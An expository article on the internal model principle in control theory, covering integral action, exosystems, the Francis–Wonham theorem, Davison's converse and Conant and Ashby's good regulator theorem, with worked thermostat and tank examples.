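# The Internal Model Principle and unmodelled disturbances in control systems and learned models

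## Feedback, disturbances and the regulation problem

The internal model principle is a result in control theory, the study of how to steer a system by measuring it and acting on it. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established it in the mid-1970s. It states that any controller that completely removes a persistent disturbance, and still does so when the controlled system changes a little, contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says informally that a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics behind the signals it has to track. Engineers mostly use the principle to design controllers. Biologists and neuroscientists use it as a hint about what to look for inside an organism that copes well with its surroundings, as *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and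 colleagues, 2022) describes. The principle may also have a bearing on trained neural networks, whose weights usually stay fixed after training while their inputs keep changing, but how much of it carries over is far from obvious.

### The parts of a control loop

When a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, the room is the plant, the system under control. The thermostat is the controller, the device that reads measurements and chooses the plant's input, which here is how much heat to supply. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant does next. Temperature is enough for a crude model of a room, while a car on a road needs both position and velocity. Open doors, cold weather and a crowd of guests are disturbances, which are inputs that change the room's temperature but that the thermostat doesn't choose.

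Feedback means that the controller's action depends on the measured result. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, since it burns for the same two hours in a mild week and a freezing one. A thermostat has it. The quantity that matters most is the regulated error, the difference between what the plant does and what it should do: a room at 18 degrees with the dial at 20 has an error of −2. (Many textbooks flip the sign, which changes nothing of substance.)

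Feedback connects the plant and controller in a closed loop, so each affects the other. The loop is stable if it settles back to rest when there are no disturbances, and if a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. A loop can be unstable even when the plant and controller are each stable on their own. For example, in a shower with a long pipe, the water temperature changes some seconds after the bather turns the tap. If the water is cold, the bather turns the tap too far, gets scalding water, and then overcorrects toward cold.

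The exosystem is the process that generates the disturbances and the reference signals (the values the plant should follow). The controller cannot influence it. For a heated room, the daily cycle of outdoor temperature is part of the exosystem, because heating the room does not change it.

### A constant disturbance

One small plant is enough to show most of what matters:

x' = −x + u + d

Here x' is the rate of change of x, u is the input the controller sets, and d is the disturbance. The task is to hold x at zero, so x is both the plant's state and the regulated error. The term −x makes the plant drift back towards zero by itself, as a room drifts towards the temperature of its surroundings.

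Cruise control has the same form as this toy equation. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) uses a linear model of a car travelling at about 20 metres per second. In this model, the speed deviation changes at a rate of −0.01 times itself, plus 1.32 times the change in throttle, minus 9.8 times the slope of the road. A long, even hill is therefore a constant disturbance.

Now set d = 1 and leave it there. With no control at all, x settles at 1. The obvious remedy is proportional control, which pushes back in proportion to the error. With u = −x the plant becomes x' = −2x + 1, which comes to rest at x = 0.5. Half the disturbance's effect remains. A stronger push, u = −kx with a larger gain k, gives

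x' = −(1 + k)x + 1, which settles at x = 1/(1 + k).

A gain of 2 leaves an error of 0.33, a gain of 5 leaves 0.17, and a gain of 99 still leaves 0.01. No finite gain eliminates the error, because holding x at zero requires a constant input of u = −1, and a proportional controller outputs nothing when x is zero.

Raising the gain can also make a loop oscillate and become unstable, although this does not happen with the example plant. Åström and Murray apply proportional control to a chain of three lags, each equivalent to the example plant, and make a step change in the reference. The errors are again 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 at gains of 1, 2 and 5, but the output oscillates more as the gain rises, and the loop is unstable at a gain of 8.

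### Integral action

The cure is to let the controller act on accumulated past error as well as on present error. Add a variable z that sums the error over time, and feed it back:

z' = x, u = −x − z

This is called integral action, and the part of the controller that holds z is an integrator. The closed loop is x' = −2x − z + 1 together with z' = x. It can be at rest only if z' = 0, which means x = 0, and the first equation then gives z = 1. Starting from x = 0 and z = 0, the exact solution is x(t) = te^(−t). The error rises to about 0.37 at t = 1 and falls below 0.02 by t = 6, while z approaches 1.

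So the controller is still pushing when the error is zero. The integrator's input is then zero, but its stored value is exactly what cancels d. The integrator accumulated the error until the push matched the disturbance, and with no error left, the stored value stopped changing. No one had to enter the number 1 in advance.

Differentiating the first equation shows the same thing from another side. Since z' = x,

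x'' + 2x' + x = d'

The disturbance now enters only through its rate of change, d'. If the disturbance is constant, d' = 0, so it drops out of the equation whatever its size, and the stable loop takes x to zero. This is the simplest case of the internal model principle, because an integrator with zero input obeys z' = 0, the same equation that every constant obeys.

Åström and Murray give a more general version of this argument, in which the plant need not be linear and its properties may change over time. If the input and the error both settle to steady values, the integral of the error must settle too, and it can do so only if the error goes to zero. The argument does assume that a steady state exists, which the designer has to ensure. In the example plant, with u = −kx − cz, the loop is stable for any positive k and c, but a large c makes it oscillate. In plants with more lag, too much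 integral action can make the loop unstable.

Engineers found integral action long before they had a theory for it. James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) distinguished two sorts of speed regulator for engines. A "moderator" applies a braking force that depends on the excess speed. When the driving power increases, the machine runs permanently faster, by the extra power divided by the strength of the regulator, which is another form of the 1/(1 + k) error. A "governor" moves a separate piece that keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high, so the machine returns exactly to its normal speed. Maxwell also noted that too strong a governor makes the machine jerk and "dance".

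Ship steering raised the same problem. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) recounts how Minorsky analysed automatic helmsmen in 1922. If the rudder's angle depends only on the ship's deviation from its course and on how fast that deviation is changing, a steady wind leaves a steady error in the heading. If the same quantities instead set how fast the rudder moves, the error disappears. Minorsky proved this using the differentiation above, in which the wind's constant torque has a derivative of zero. However, his 1923 trials on the battleship *New Mexico* used the version he had called impractical.

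In factories, an operator often did the integrating by hand, adjusting the "reset" value of an early proportional controller until the remaining error was gone. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) describes inventors who watched operators do this and then built machines that did the same. One such machine was the Foxboro company's Stabilog controller of 1931, which sold poorly until the company published a brochure explaining what it was for. Combined proportional and integral control, sometimes with a third term for the error's rate of change, is now standard in industry. Åström and Murray quote a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, 97 per cent of which were of this type.

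### Exosystems

Constant disturbances are one family, and other families obey other differential equations. An exosystem is such an equation together with its starting values. In the table, w₁ and w₂ are the exosystem's state variables, and the disturbance is d = w₁.

| Disturbance | Exosystem | What the equation determines | What the starting values determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | w₁' = 0 | that d never changes | its level |
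| Ramp | w₁' = w₂, w₂' = 0 | that d follows a straight line | its initial level and its slope |
| Sinusoid | w₁' = ωw₂, w₂' = −ωw₁ | the frequency ω | its amplitude and its phase |

The solution of the sinusoid's equations is d = A sin(ωt + φ). The amplitude A and phase φ depend on the exosystem's initial state, while ω is a parameter of the equations. Outdoor temperature has a 24-hour period, so a designer knows ω in advance and does not need to know whether tomorrow's swing will be five degrees or fifteen, or exactly when it will peak. Combining exosystems produces sums of these signals, such as a constant plus a daily cycle.

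This assumption lies between two less useful ones. A designer who knew the whole future disturbance could compute the input that cancels it, and one who knew only bounds on the disturbance could at best guarantee a bounded error. A designer who knows the family of possible disturbances, but not which one will occur, can still aim for exact cancellation. Bin and colleagues state the regulation problem as follows: find a controller that works from the available measurements, keeps the plant's state bounded, and brings the regulated error to zero for every signal the exosystem can generate. This definition also covers reference signals, since a moving target is another outside signal that enters the error. When the error tends to exactly zero, the controller achieves asymptotic regulation.

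In *Effective Techniques for the Identification and Accommodation of Disturbances*, Johnson (1989) derives the exosystem's equation from recordings of the disturbance. The engineer looks for recurring shapes, writes the disturbance as a sum of those shapes with unknown weights, and then finds the differential equation whose general solution is that sum. If no shape stands out, a polynomial in time with one to four coefficients is, in Johnson's experience, adequate for most applications. The weights may jump occasionally, as when a car passes from one even slope to another, but the jumps must be separated by at least the loop's settling time, which is roughly six time units in the example above. If they come much faster, the disturbance no longer has a usable shape and is just noise.

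### Four kinds of surprise

"Unexpected disturbance" can mean several different things, and a controller that handles one easily may fail at another. It helps to distinguish them by which part of the equations differs from what the designer assumed.

The mildest case is a disturbance from a known class with an unknown amplitude. Suppose the designer expected d = 1 but the disturbance is 3. This changes only the exosystem's initial value. The integrator settles at 3 instead of 1, and the error follows 3te^(−t) instead of te^(−t), so it still goes to zero.

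Changing the plant is a more serious test. Suppose the heater weakens to 80 per cent of its strength, so that x' = −x + 0.8u + d with d = 1. A controller that always applies the precomputed correction u = −1, which was perfect for the old plant, now leaves an error of 0.2. With integral action, z rises to 1.25 and the error returns to zero without retuning. Structural stability means that asymptotic regulation survives small changes in the plant, with the exosystem unchanged. Regulation may not survive larger changes. If someone reverses the heater's wiring, so that it cools when it should heat, the loop becomes unstable and the integrator increases the error.

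A persistent disturbance is unmodelled in the strict sense if the controller's internal model cannot generate it. For example, the plant may be as the designer supposed, but a sinusoid enters a loop that contains only an integrator. The right-hand side of x'' + 2x' + x = d' is zero for a constant disturbance but not for a sinusoid, so the error does not die out. A constant disturbance of any size is still modelled, although a real heater has a maximum output, which the linear equations leave out.

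A one-off event differs from all of these because it ends, as when someone opens a door for a minute or a gust strikes an aircraft and passes. Any stable loop then returns to where it was heading before, even without an internal model. But asymptotic regulation concerns only the limit as time goes to infinity, so a controller can satisfy the definition and still allow serious damage during a ten-second gust. Real events often mix the categories. When a constant disturbance jumps from 1 to 3 and stays there, the jump is a one-off event and the new level is an unknown amplitude within the known class.

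### The question of the 1970s

By the 1930s, largely through research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, engineers had a sound mathematical theory of feedback for simple linear systems. In Wonham's summary of what followed, feedback of the error alone needs high gain to reduce the final error, but adding a model of the signal's generator brings the error to zero at moderate gain, even when the plant's parameters are somewhat off.

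Work on regulator theory in the following decades partly neglected this. Johnson (1971), in *Accomodation of external disturbances in linear regulator and servomechanism problems*, complained that the theory either ignored disturbances or represented them as initial conditions on the plant, which treats every disturbance as a one-off event. Controllers designed this way could miss their specifications when a disturbance persisted. Johnson and others began to put persistent disturbances back into the theory, and within a few years the work had moved from constant disturbances to much wider classes. *Robust Solution of the Linear Servomechanism Problem* (1974) took a method that J. B. Pearson, R. W. Shields and P. W. Staats had presented that same summer for constant outside signals and extended it to arbitrary ones.

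Integral action rejects constant disturbances, but its success does not show that a controller needs an integrator to do so. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that for linear systems, any controller that keeps rejecting constant disturbances as the plant ages must contain an integrator or its equivalent.

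## What Francis and Wonham proved

The theorem of 1975 covers plants with any number of inputs and any number of quantities to regulate, so it needs a more general notation than the one-variable examples above. The plant, the exosystem and the regulated error are

x' = Ax + Bu + Pw

w' = Sw

e = Cx − Qw

Now x, u, w and e are lists of numbers, and the capital letters are matrices, or tables of fixed coefficients. A describes how the plant's state x changes without inputs or disturbances, B how the controller's inputs u affect it, and P how the exosystem's state w disturbs it. Cx contains the plant quantities to be controlled, and Qw contains their target values. S contains the coefficients of the exosystem's equations.

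### The theorem

The plant, exosystem and controller are all linear, with coefficients that don't change over time. The outside signals must also persist. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, points out that if w decays to zero on its own, the problem reduces to making the loop stable, and no model is necessary.

Suppose that a controller makes the loop stable and brings e to zero from every starting state, and that both properties still hold after small changes in the plant. Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must use feedback of the regulated error and must contain, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the exosystem's dynamics. They published a further account in 1976 as *The internal model principle of control theory*.

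The theorem depends on which "small changes in the plant" are allowed, and Francis and Wonham restricted them to specified types. *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (Paunonen, 2015) explicitly lists the allowed changes for a later version of the theorem, which also covers plants such as a heated plate whose temperature varies from point to point. The matrices A, B and C may change slightly. P and Q, which describe how the outside signals enter, may change by any amount. In every case the loop must remain stable, and S stays the same.

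A controller needs error feedback because, if its measurements do not determine e, some small change in the plant will alter e and leave the measurements as they were. For example, suppose a thermostat measures the temperature of a hall, but its owner wants to keep a bedroom at 20 degrees. The bedroom is normally one degree cooler than the hall, so the owner sets the thermostat to 21. If a draught then makes the bedroom a degree and a half cooler than the hall, without changing the hall's temperature, the thermostat does not respond and the bedroom stays at 19.5 degrees for good.

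Exact regulation therefore also depends on the sensor. If a thermometer reads 5 per cent high, an integrator will bring the reading to the target but leave the true temperature about 5 per cent below the target.

### A proof for one input and one output

For a plant with a single input and a single regulated quantity, the need for an internal model comes down to the division of polynomials. Let the letter s stand for "take the rate of change of", so that sx means x' and s²x means x''. The example plant x' = −x + u then becomes (s + 1)x = u. In general, the plant's output y obeys

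D y = N u

where D and N are polynomials in s with no common factor. Engineers write such a plant as N/D, and the example plant is 1/(s + 1). The controller has the same form, Dc u = −Nc e. For the integral controller of the previous section, u = −x − z with z' = x, differentiating once gives su = −(s + 1)x, so Dc = s and Nc = s + 1.

Let v be a disturbance at the plant's output, so that e = y + v. A target r enters as v = −r. The exosystem generates v, so v satisfies Gv = 0, where G is the exosystem's characteristic polynomial. G is s for constants, s² for ramps, and s² + ω² for sinusoids.

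Substituting y = e − v into the plant's equation gives De = Nu + Dv. Applying Dc to both sides and replacing Dc u by −Nc e gives

(D·Dc + N·Nc) e = D·Dc v

The loop is stable when all the roots of the polynomial on the left, D·Dc + N·Nc, have negative real parts, because every solution of (D·Dc + N·Nc)e = 0 then decays to zero. With the integral controller, the polynomial is (s + 1)s + (s + 1), or (s + 1)², which corresponds to the same x'' + 2x' + x as before.

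Now suppose that the error tends to zero for every v the exosystem can generate. The error is a sum of exponentials and similar terms, so its rates of change tend to zero with it, and so does the whole left-hand side. The right-hand side, D·Dc v, must therefore tend to zero too. But D·Dc v is itself a signal that the exosystem could generate, since applying G to it gives D·Dc Gv, which is zero. No signal in that family dies away unless it is zero all along. So D·Dc v = 0 for every v in the family, and this is possible only if G divides D·Dc. (If the division left a remainder, the remainder would be a polynomial of lower degree than G that still turned every one of the exosystem's signals into zero, and only the zero polynomial does that.)

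This result holds for a single, perfectly known plant, and the factors of G could come from either the controller's Dc or the plant's D. If any come from D, the plant and the exosystem share a root. But almost any change in the plant's coefficients, however small, moves the roots of D so that none is a root of G. After a small change the loop is still stable, because the roots of D·Dc + N·Nc have also moved only slightly. Since D and G no longer share a root, G divides D·Dc only if it divides Dc. G must therefore divide Dc for exact regulation to survive small changes in the plant.

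Divisibility also gives "internal model" an exact meaning in this case. When the error is zero, the controller's equation becomes Dc u = 0. If G divides Dc, every signal that satisfies Gv = 0 also satisfies that equation, so the controller can keep producing any of the exosystem's signals with no input.

The converse follows from the same formula. If G divides Dc, the right-hand side is zero for any N and D, so the error tends to zero for every plant with which the loop is stable, including plants very different from the one the controller was designed for.

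### Why the requirement of structural stability matters

Both conclusions of the theorem would be false without the requirement that regulation persist under small changes. For example, suppose the plant is x' = −x + bu and the target is x = 1, where b is the strength of the heater and the designer believes that b = 1. If the designer is right, the constant input u = 1 brings x to exactly 1 with no feedback and no internal model. If b is really 0.95, x settles at 0.95, a permanent error of 5 per cent.

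| Controller | x settles at, if b = 1 | x settles at, if b = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input: u = 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Fixed input with proportional feedback: u = 1 − (x − 1) | 1 | 0.974 |
| Integral action: u = −(x − 1) − z, with z' = x − 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding proportional feedback to the fixed input roughly halves the error, but only the integrator removes it. The first two controllers contain the number 1, which is correct for only one value of b, while the integrator contains the equation that all constants satisfy.

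The fixed input lacks feedback, but a controller can have feedback, regulate exactly, and still contain no internal model. Suppose a pump adds or removes water from a tank at the rate u, so that the water level h follows h' = u. With proportional control, u = −(h − r), the level settles at exactly the target r. The controller has no integrator, but the tank does, because the level is the accumulated flow. In the notation of the proof, D = s, so the plant supplies the factor G = s. If the tank leaks slightly, so that h' = −0.05h + u, the level settles at r/1.05, nearly 5 per cent too low, because D is now s + 0.05 and neither the tank nor the controller supplies the factor s.

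The tank example also shows that perturbing the plant isn't the only way to force the model into the controller. Leave the tank watertight, but suppose the pump delivers a constant amount d more than the controller requests. The level then settles at r + d. For a disturbance at the plant's input, the formula above becomes

(D·Dc + N·Nc) e = N·Dc d

so exact regulation requires G to divide N·Dc. A controller that must handle both constant targets and constant input disturbances therefore needs G to divide D·Dc and N·Dc. Since D and N have no common factor, G must divide Dc. Laakkonen and Quadrat (2017), in *A Fractional Representation Approach to the Robust Regulation Problem for SISO Systems*, prove this in a general algebraic setting ("SISO" means single-input, single-output). Any controller that makes the loop stable and regulates exactly against outside signals at both places is automatically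 robust to changes in the plant. With several inputs and outputs this is no longer true, as the example of two rooms below shows.

### Davison's converse

Wonham concentrates on showing that an internal model is necessary for robust regulation, and calls achieving that regulation "largely a matter of technology". But designers also need the converse, that a controller with an internal model will work, to use the principle as a design method. Bin and colleagues credit the converse to Edward Davison, a colleague of Wonham's at the University of Toronto.

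Davison (1976), in *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems*, showed that every robust controller consists of two devices, a servocompensator and a stabilising compensator. The servocompensator takes the error as its input and contains the internal model, and it generalises the integrator of classical control. The stabilising compensator serves only to stabilise the combination of plant and servocompensator. Davison allowed any change in the plant, even a large one, as long as the loop remains stable.

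For one input and one output, the method can be written with polynomials. The designer sets Dc = G·D₁, where D₁ is still free, and the loop's polynomial becomes D·G·D₁ + N·Nc. If N has no factor in common with either D or G, then by a standard result on polynomials, the designer can choose D₁ and Nc to give the loop any desired roots, within limits on the degrees. The internal model makes the long-run error zero, and the choice of D₁ and Nc determines stability and speed.

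This design fails only if N and G share a root. Suppose N = s and the disturbance is constant. Then the plant's output depends only on how the input changes, so a constant input eventually produces no output and cannot cancel the disturbance. Algebraically, both terms of D·G·D₁ + N·Nc contain the factor s, so the loop has a root at zero whatever the designer chooses and cannot be stable. The roots of N are the zeros of the plant, and the KTH chapter gives the general condition that no zero of the plant may coincide with a root of the exosystem.

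Davison proved that a robust controller exists for "almost all" plants if the plant has at least as many independent inputs as regulated outputs and the measurements include all the regulated outputs. If either condition fails, no robust controller exists. The first condition is needed because, for example, one heater cannot hold two rooms at independently chosen temperatures. The example of the hall and the bedroom shows why the second is needed.

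### The regulator equations

The polynomial proof shows what the controller must contain, but not what it has to do in the long run. Control theorists work that out with a pair of matrix equations. These equations are part of the algebraic treatment that *The linear multivariable regulator problem* (Francis, 1976) proposed as a simpler alternative to earlier solutions.

Suppose the loop is stable and regulation is exact. After the transients have died away, everything in the loop moves in step with the exosystem, so the plant's state is some fixed combination of the exosystem's state, x = Πw, and so is the plant's input, u = Γw. Here Π and Γ are matrices still to be found. If x = Πw, then x' = Πw' = ΠSw. Putting this into the plant's equation, and setting the error to zero, gives

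ΠS = AΠ + BΓ + P

0 = CΠ − Q

In the first equation, ΠS is the rate at which the plant's state must move to stay in step with the exosystem. AΠ is the part of that motion the plant produces by itself, P is the disturbance's contribution, and BΓ is what the controller must add to make up the difference. The second equation requires the regulated error to be zero everywhere along this path. The KTH chapter proves that, under mild conditions on stability and measurement, a controller that solves the regulation problem exists if and only if these equations have a solution.

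An example from the same chapter shows what a solution looks like. A plant has a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, with

x₁' = x₂

x₂' = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + bu + dw₁

where w₁ is an unknown constant load. The position should follow w₂, a sinusoid of frequency ω, whose exosystem is w₂' = ωw₃ and w₃' = −ωw₂. If the position equals w₂, the velocity must be ωw₃ and the acceleration −ω²w₂. Solving the second equation for u gives the input that keeps the error at zero:

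u = −[(a₁ + ω²)w₂ + a₂ωw₃ + dw₁] / b

Every parameter of the plant appears in this formula. A controller that only evaluated it would need exact values of a₁, a₂, b and d, and would go wrong as soon as one of them drifted, just as the fixed input u = 1 would. But whatever the plant's parameters are, the required input is a constant plus a sinusoid of frequency ω. Only the constant's size and the sinusoid's amplitude and phase vary from plant to plant.

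A controller that contains an integrator and an oscillator of frequency ω can produce any constant plus any sinusoid of that frequency, and feedback of the error adjusts their sizes until the error is gone. The internal model is therefore a copy of S, the exosystem's dynamics, and not of Γ, which depends on the particular plant. The controller doesn't need a model of the plant to eliminate the error in the long run, although the designer needs at least a rough one to make the loop stable.

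### One copy for each regulated output

The word "reduplicated" in the theorem applies to plants with several regulated outputs. If a plant has p outputs to regulate, the controller must contain p copies of the exosystem's dynamics, even when a single exosystem produces all the outside signals.

Two identical rooms, each with its own heater, are enough to show why. The same cold spell d affects both:

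x₁' = −x₁ + u₁ + d

x₂' = −x₂ + u₂ + d

If the plant is exactly as described, one copy of the model can regulate both outputs, because there is only one unknown constant. A single integrator accumulates the first room's error, z' = x₁, and both rooms use it, with u₁ = −x₁ − z and u₂ = −x₂ − z. The first room has the same integral controller as before, so x₁ goes to zero and z goes to d. In the second room, z then cancels d as well, so x₂ also goes to zero.

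If the second heater weakens to 80 per cent of its strength, the first room is unaffected and z still settles at d, but the second room receives a correction of only 0.8d. Its temperature settles at 0.2d/1.8, or about 0.11d, and the controller doesn't respond, because the integrator's only input is the first room's error. If the controller integrates the sum of the two errors instead, the integrator stops when the errors cancel, which in this example leaves one room at about −0.06d and the other at 0.06d. To bring both errors to zero for every small change in the plant, the controller needs a second integrator with z₂' = x₂.

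Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen give a short general proof in *On the Structure of Robust Controllers for Infinite-Dimensional Systems*. At each of the exosystem's frequencies, the controller can sustain certain signals while the error is zero. The outputs that these signals produce through the plant have to cancel the effect of the outside signals. Small changes in the plant can make that effect point in any direction in the p-dimensional space of outputs, so the controller's signals must be able to produce every direction, which takes at least p independent signals. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen also show that the match between signals and outputs is one-to-one. If two different signals produced the same outputs, their difference could circulate indefinitely without causing any error that would lead to its correction, and the loop would not be stable.

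Each copy adds to the size of the controller. If the outside signals are constants and sinusoids of one known frequency, the exosystem has three state variables, so a robust controller for two outputs needs at least six. Ramps need two integrators in series for each output. Paunonen gives the exact condition for p outputs. A controller that makes the loop stable is robust if and only if it contains each of the exosystem's modes at least p times, in independent chains at least as long as the exosystem's own.

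A natural alternative design, described in the KTH chapter, doesn't meet the condition in general. The controller estimates the states of both the plant and the exosystem from the error, then applies the input from the regulator equations. Its estimator contains one copy of S. When the plant matches the designer's model exactly, the controller regulates any number of outputs perfectly. With several outputs, however, it has the same weakness as the single integrator in the two rooms, because it relies on the designer's values for how one disturbance affects them all. Such an estimator is usually called an observer, and Davison stressed that the servocompensator is "quite distinct from an observer".

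The requirement also applies to outputs whose own targets are simple. In *Robust Regulation of MIMO Systems* ("MIMO" means multiple-input, multiple-output), Laakkonen (2017) uses the example of a laboratory rig with four connected water tanks, two inputs and two outputs. The signals to track include constants and a sinusoid, and the controller is a two-by-two matrix of transfer functions. All four entries have the denominator s(s² + 1), which combines the model of a constant with that of a sinusoid of frequency 1. A slight change in the plant's couplings can carry a sinusoid from one output into the other, so the controller needs the sinusoid's model for both. Laakkonen's proof of necessity uses only reference signals, so the model is necessary even when there are no disturbances.

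A controller needs the full set of copies to tolerate every small change. If the designer knows that only certain changes can occur, a smaller model may suffice, and Paunonen constructs such controllers. Suppose that in the two rooms the heaters keep their strength and only the insulation deteriorates. The coefficients of the terms −x₁ and −x₂ then change, but these terms vanish when the errors are zero, so the correct inputs stay the same and the single integrator remains exact. Similarly, Laakkonen notes that the full condition may be stronger than necessary when there are disturbances but no reference signals.

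### What "robust" covers

In this literature, "robust" means robust to changes in the plant. The exosystem's equations are fixed in both the theorem and Davison's converse, so the controller can handle a disturbance of unknown amplitude or phase but not one of unknown frequency. Suppose the controller contains a model of a sinusoid of frequency 1 and the disturbance has frequency 1.01. Then G is s² + 1.01², which does not divide a Dc built around s² + 1. By the first half of the proof above, the error does not tend to zero unless the plant happens to supply the missing factor. The argument that the internal model is necessary therefore also shows that exact regulation is lost when the exosystem changes, however slightly. Bin and colleagues state that the regulators of Francis, Wonham and Davison cannot deal with uncertainty in the exosystem.

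The theorem also covers only a change from one constant plant to another, slightly different constant plant. It does not cover a plant whose parameters keep changing while the controller runs, although a controller can usually follow changes that are slow compared with its own response. The proofs here are for linear equations. Bin and colleagues trace the first extension to nonlinear plants, which allowed only constant outside signals, to Francis and Wonham's work in the 1970s.

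The theorem does not cover transients. In the earlier example with d = 1, the controller u = −x − z brought the error below 0.02 within six time units. Weakening the integral term to u = −x − 0.01z leaves the internal model intact, and the error still tends to zero, but it first rises to almost 0.5 and then takes about 640 time units to fall below 0.02. Both controllers satisfy every condition of the theorem, but the second would be nearly useless in a real room. Under Paunonen's conditions the error decays exponentially, at a rate that depends on the rest of the design.

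An internal model is necessary only for exact regulation. The earlier proportional controller with a gain of 99 has no integrator and leaves an error of 0.01, and the error stays close to that if the plant changes by a few per cent. If an error of this size is acceptable, the theorem gives no reason to expect the controller to contain a model of the disturbance.

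## What counts as an internal model

In the linear theorem, an internal model is the controller's ability to keep producing the exosystem's signals while the error is zero. This definition relies on differential equations. Wonham later restated the principle using only sets and functions, while cyberneticists, biologists and philosophers have used the word "model" in both weaker and stronger senses. The conclusions one may draw from "this system contains an internal model" depend on which sense is meant.

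### The principle without equations

In Wonham's setting, time is discrete. The exosystem, plant and controller each have a finite number of possible states, and one fixed, deterministic rule maps each joint state to the next. The rule need not be linear.

Suppose the weather outside a room cycles through mild, cool and cold, and the room needs 1, 2 or 3 units of heat respectively to stay at its target temperature. The heater has three settings that supply these amounts. If the error is zero, the controller moves to the next setting, returning to 1 after 3. Otherwise it keeps the current setting. A heater that starts at setting 3 in mild weather supplies the wrong amount of heat in the mild and cool steps, then the right amount from the cold step onward. From any start, it is wrong for at most two steps.

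The target set K contains the joint states with zero error, which here are (mild, 1), (cool, 2) and (cold, 3). The example leaves out the room's own state because the weather and the setting determine it. In larger systems, K usually includes states that the system soon leaves, such as that of a cold room passing through 20 degrees as it warms. Wonham assumes perfect regulation, meaning that the system eventually enters K and stays there. He also assumes that in the long run each exosystem state occurs in exactly one joint state.

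The feedback condition requires that inside K, while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its own current state. The name is confusing because the condition describes the controller when feedback does nothing. But a controller that responds only to the error gets no information from an error of zero, so its next state can depend only on its current one. This requirement is strong, and Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that many controllers violate it. For example, a controller that must keep a draughty room within a degree of its target has to react to draughts while the room is still inside that margin, so its next state never depends on its current state alone.

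The remaining condition is detectability, which means that once regulation is perfect, an observer must be able to work out the exosystem's state by watching only the controller's states.

Let c(mild), c(cool) and c(cold) be the controller's state in each kind of weather once regulation is perfect. Nothing so far implies that these states are the settings 1, 2 and 3, or even that they differ.

Under the feedback condition, the controller's current state determines its next state whenever the error is zero. So a single rule, F, describes how the controller runs on its own.

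When the weather goes from mild to cool, the controller goes from c(mild) to c(cool). F governs that move, so F(c(mild)) = c(cool). Likewise, F(c(cool)) = c(cold) and F(c(cold)) = c(mild). The controller's rule therefore follows the weather's rule step by step.

Lastly, the copy keeps every weather state distinct. Suppose that c(mild) and c(cool) were the same state. Applying F to both would give c(cool) = c(cold), so all three would be the same and the controller would never change. Nobody could then work out the weather by watching the controller, which contradicts detectability. The other pairs lead to the same contradiction, so the controller has three distinct states, and F cycles through them in the same order as the weather. The general proof works the same way. If two exosystem states shared a controller state, the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases, which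 detectability rules out.

The controller may need different states even for conditions that call for the same action. If cool and cold weather both need 2 units of heat, the controller must still distinguish them, because mild weather follows only one of them. But if all three kinds of weather need the same heat, one setting is enough and detectability fails. Wonham fixes this by merging exosystem states that make no difference to the controller. The merged weather has one state, so the theorem then implies only that a one-state controller copies a one-state exosystem.

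In another version, Wonham derives the feedback condition from robustness. It assumes that regulation remains perfect as the parameters of the plant and exosystem vary, and that they vary enough to take the plant and exosystem through all their possible states while the controller's state stays the same. The controller's next state is also the same throughout, so it can depend only on the controller's current state, which is the feedback condition. The exosystem's parameters change its current state but not its rule, so this version, like the linear one, does not guarantee perfect regulation if the rule changes.

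Wonham describes the result as a crude picture of a "primitive" intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation as open questions.

### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

A few years before the linear theorem, Conant and Ashby (1970) made a much broader claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They concluded that anyone who designs a regulator must first build a model, and that a successful and efficient brain must model its environment.

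Conant and Ashby's setup has a system that produces events S, a regulator that produces events R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator succeeds when Z has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They chose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

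For example, suppose the weather is warm or cold with equal probability, and the regulator opens or shuts a window. The room is comfortable if the window is open in warm weather or shut in cold weather. A regulator that tosses a coin makes the room comfortable half the time, so the outcome has an entropy of one bit. A regulator that matches the window to the weather always makes the room comfortable, so the entropy is zero.

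The proof has two steps. First, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same system event with different actions that lead to different outcomes. Moving some probability from one action to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only when the outcome stays the same. Second, since those actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others. It then has exactly one action for each system event, so R is a function of S. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

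This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. One example would be a regulator that shuts the window with its left or right hand at random. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) credit blog posts by the mathematician John Baez (2016) and by John Wentworth (2021) with pointing out the gap between "every" and "some". Baez also complained that Conant and Ashby state neither their hypotheses nor their conclusion clearly. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the theorem correct but trivial.

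Conant and Ashby's definition of a model requires only a function, so even a constant qualifies. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator always holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, and by this definition that angle is a model of where the hole is. Thobani also notes that low entropy need not mean success in the ordinary sense. In the window example, a regulator that always does the opposite of what the weather calls for also has an entropy of zero, because the room is always uncomfortable.

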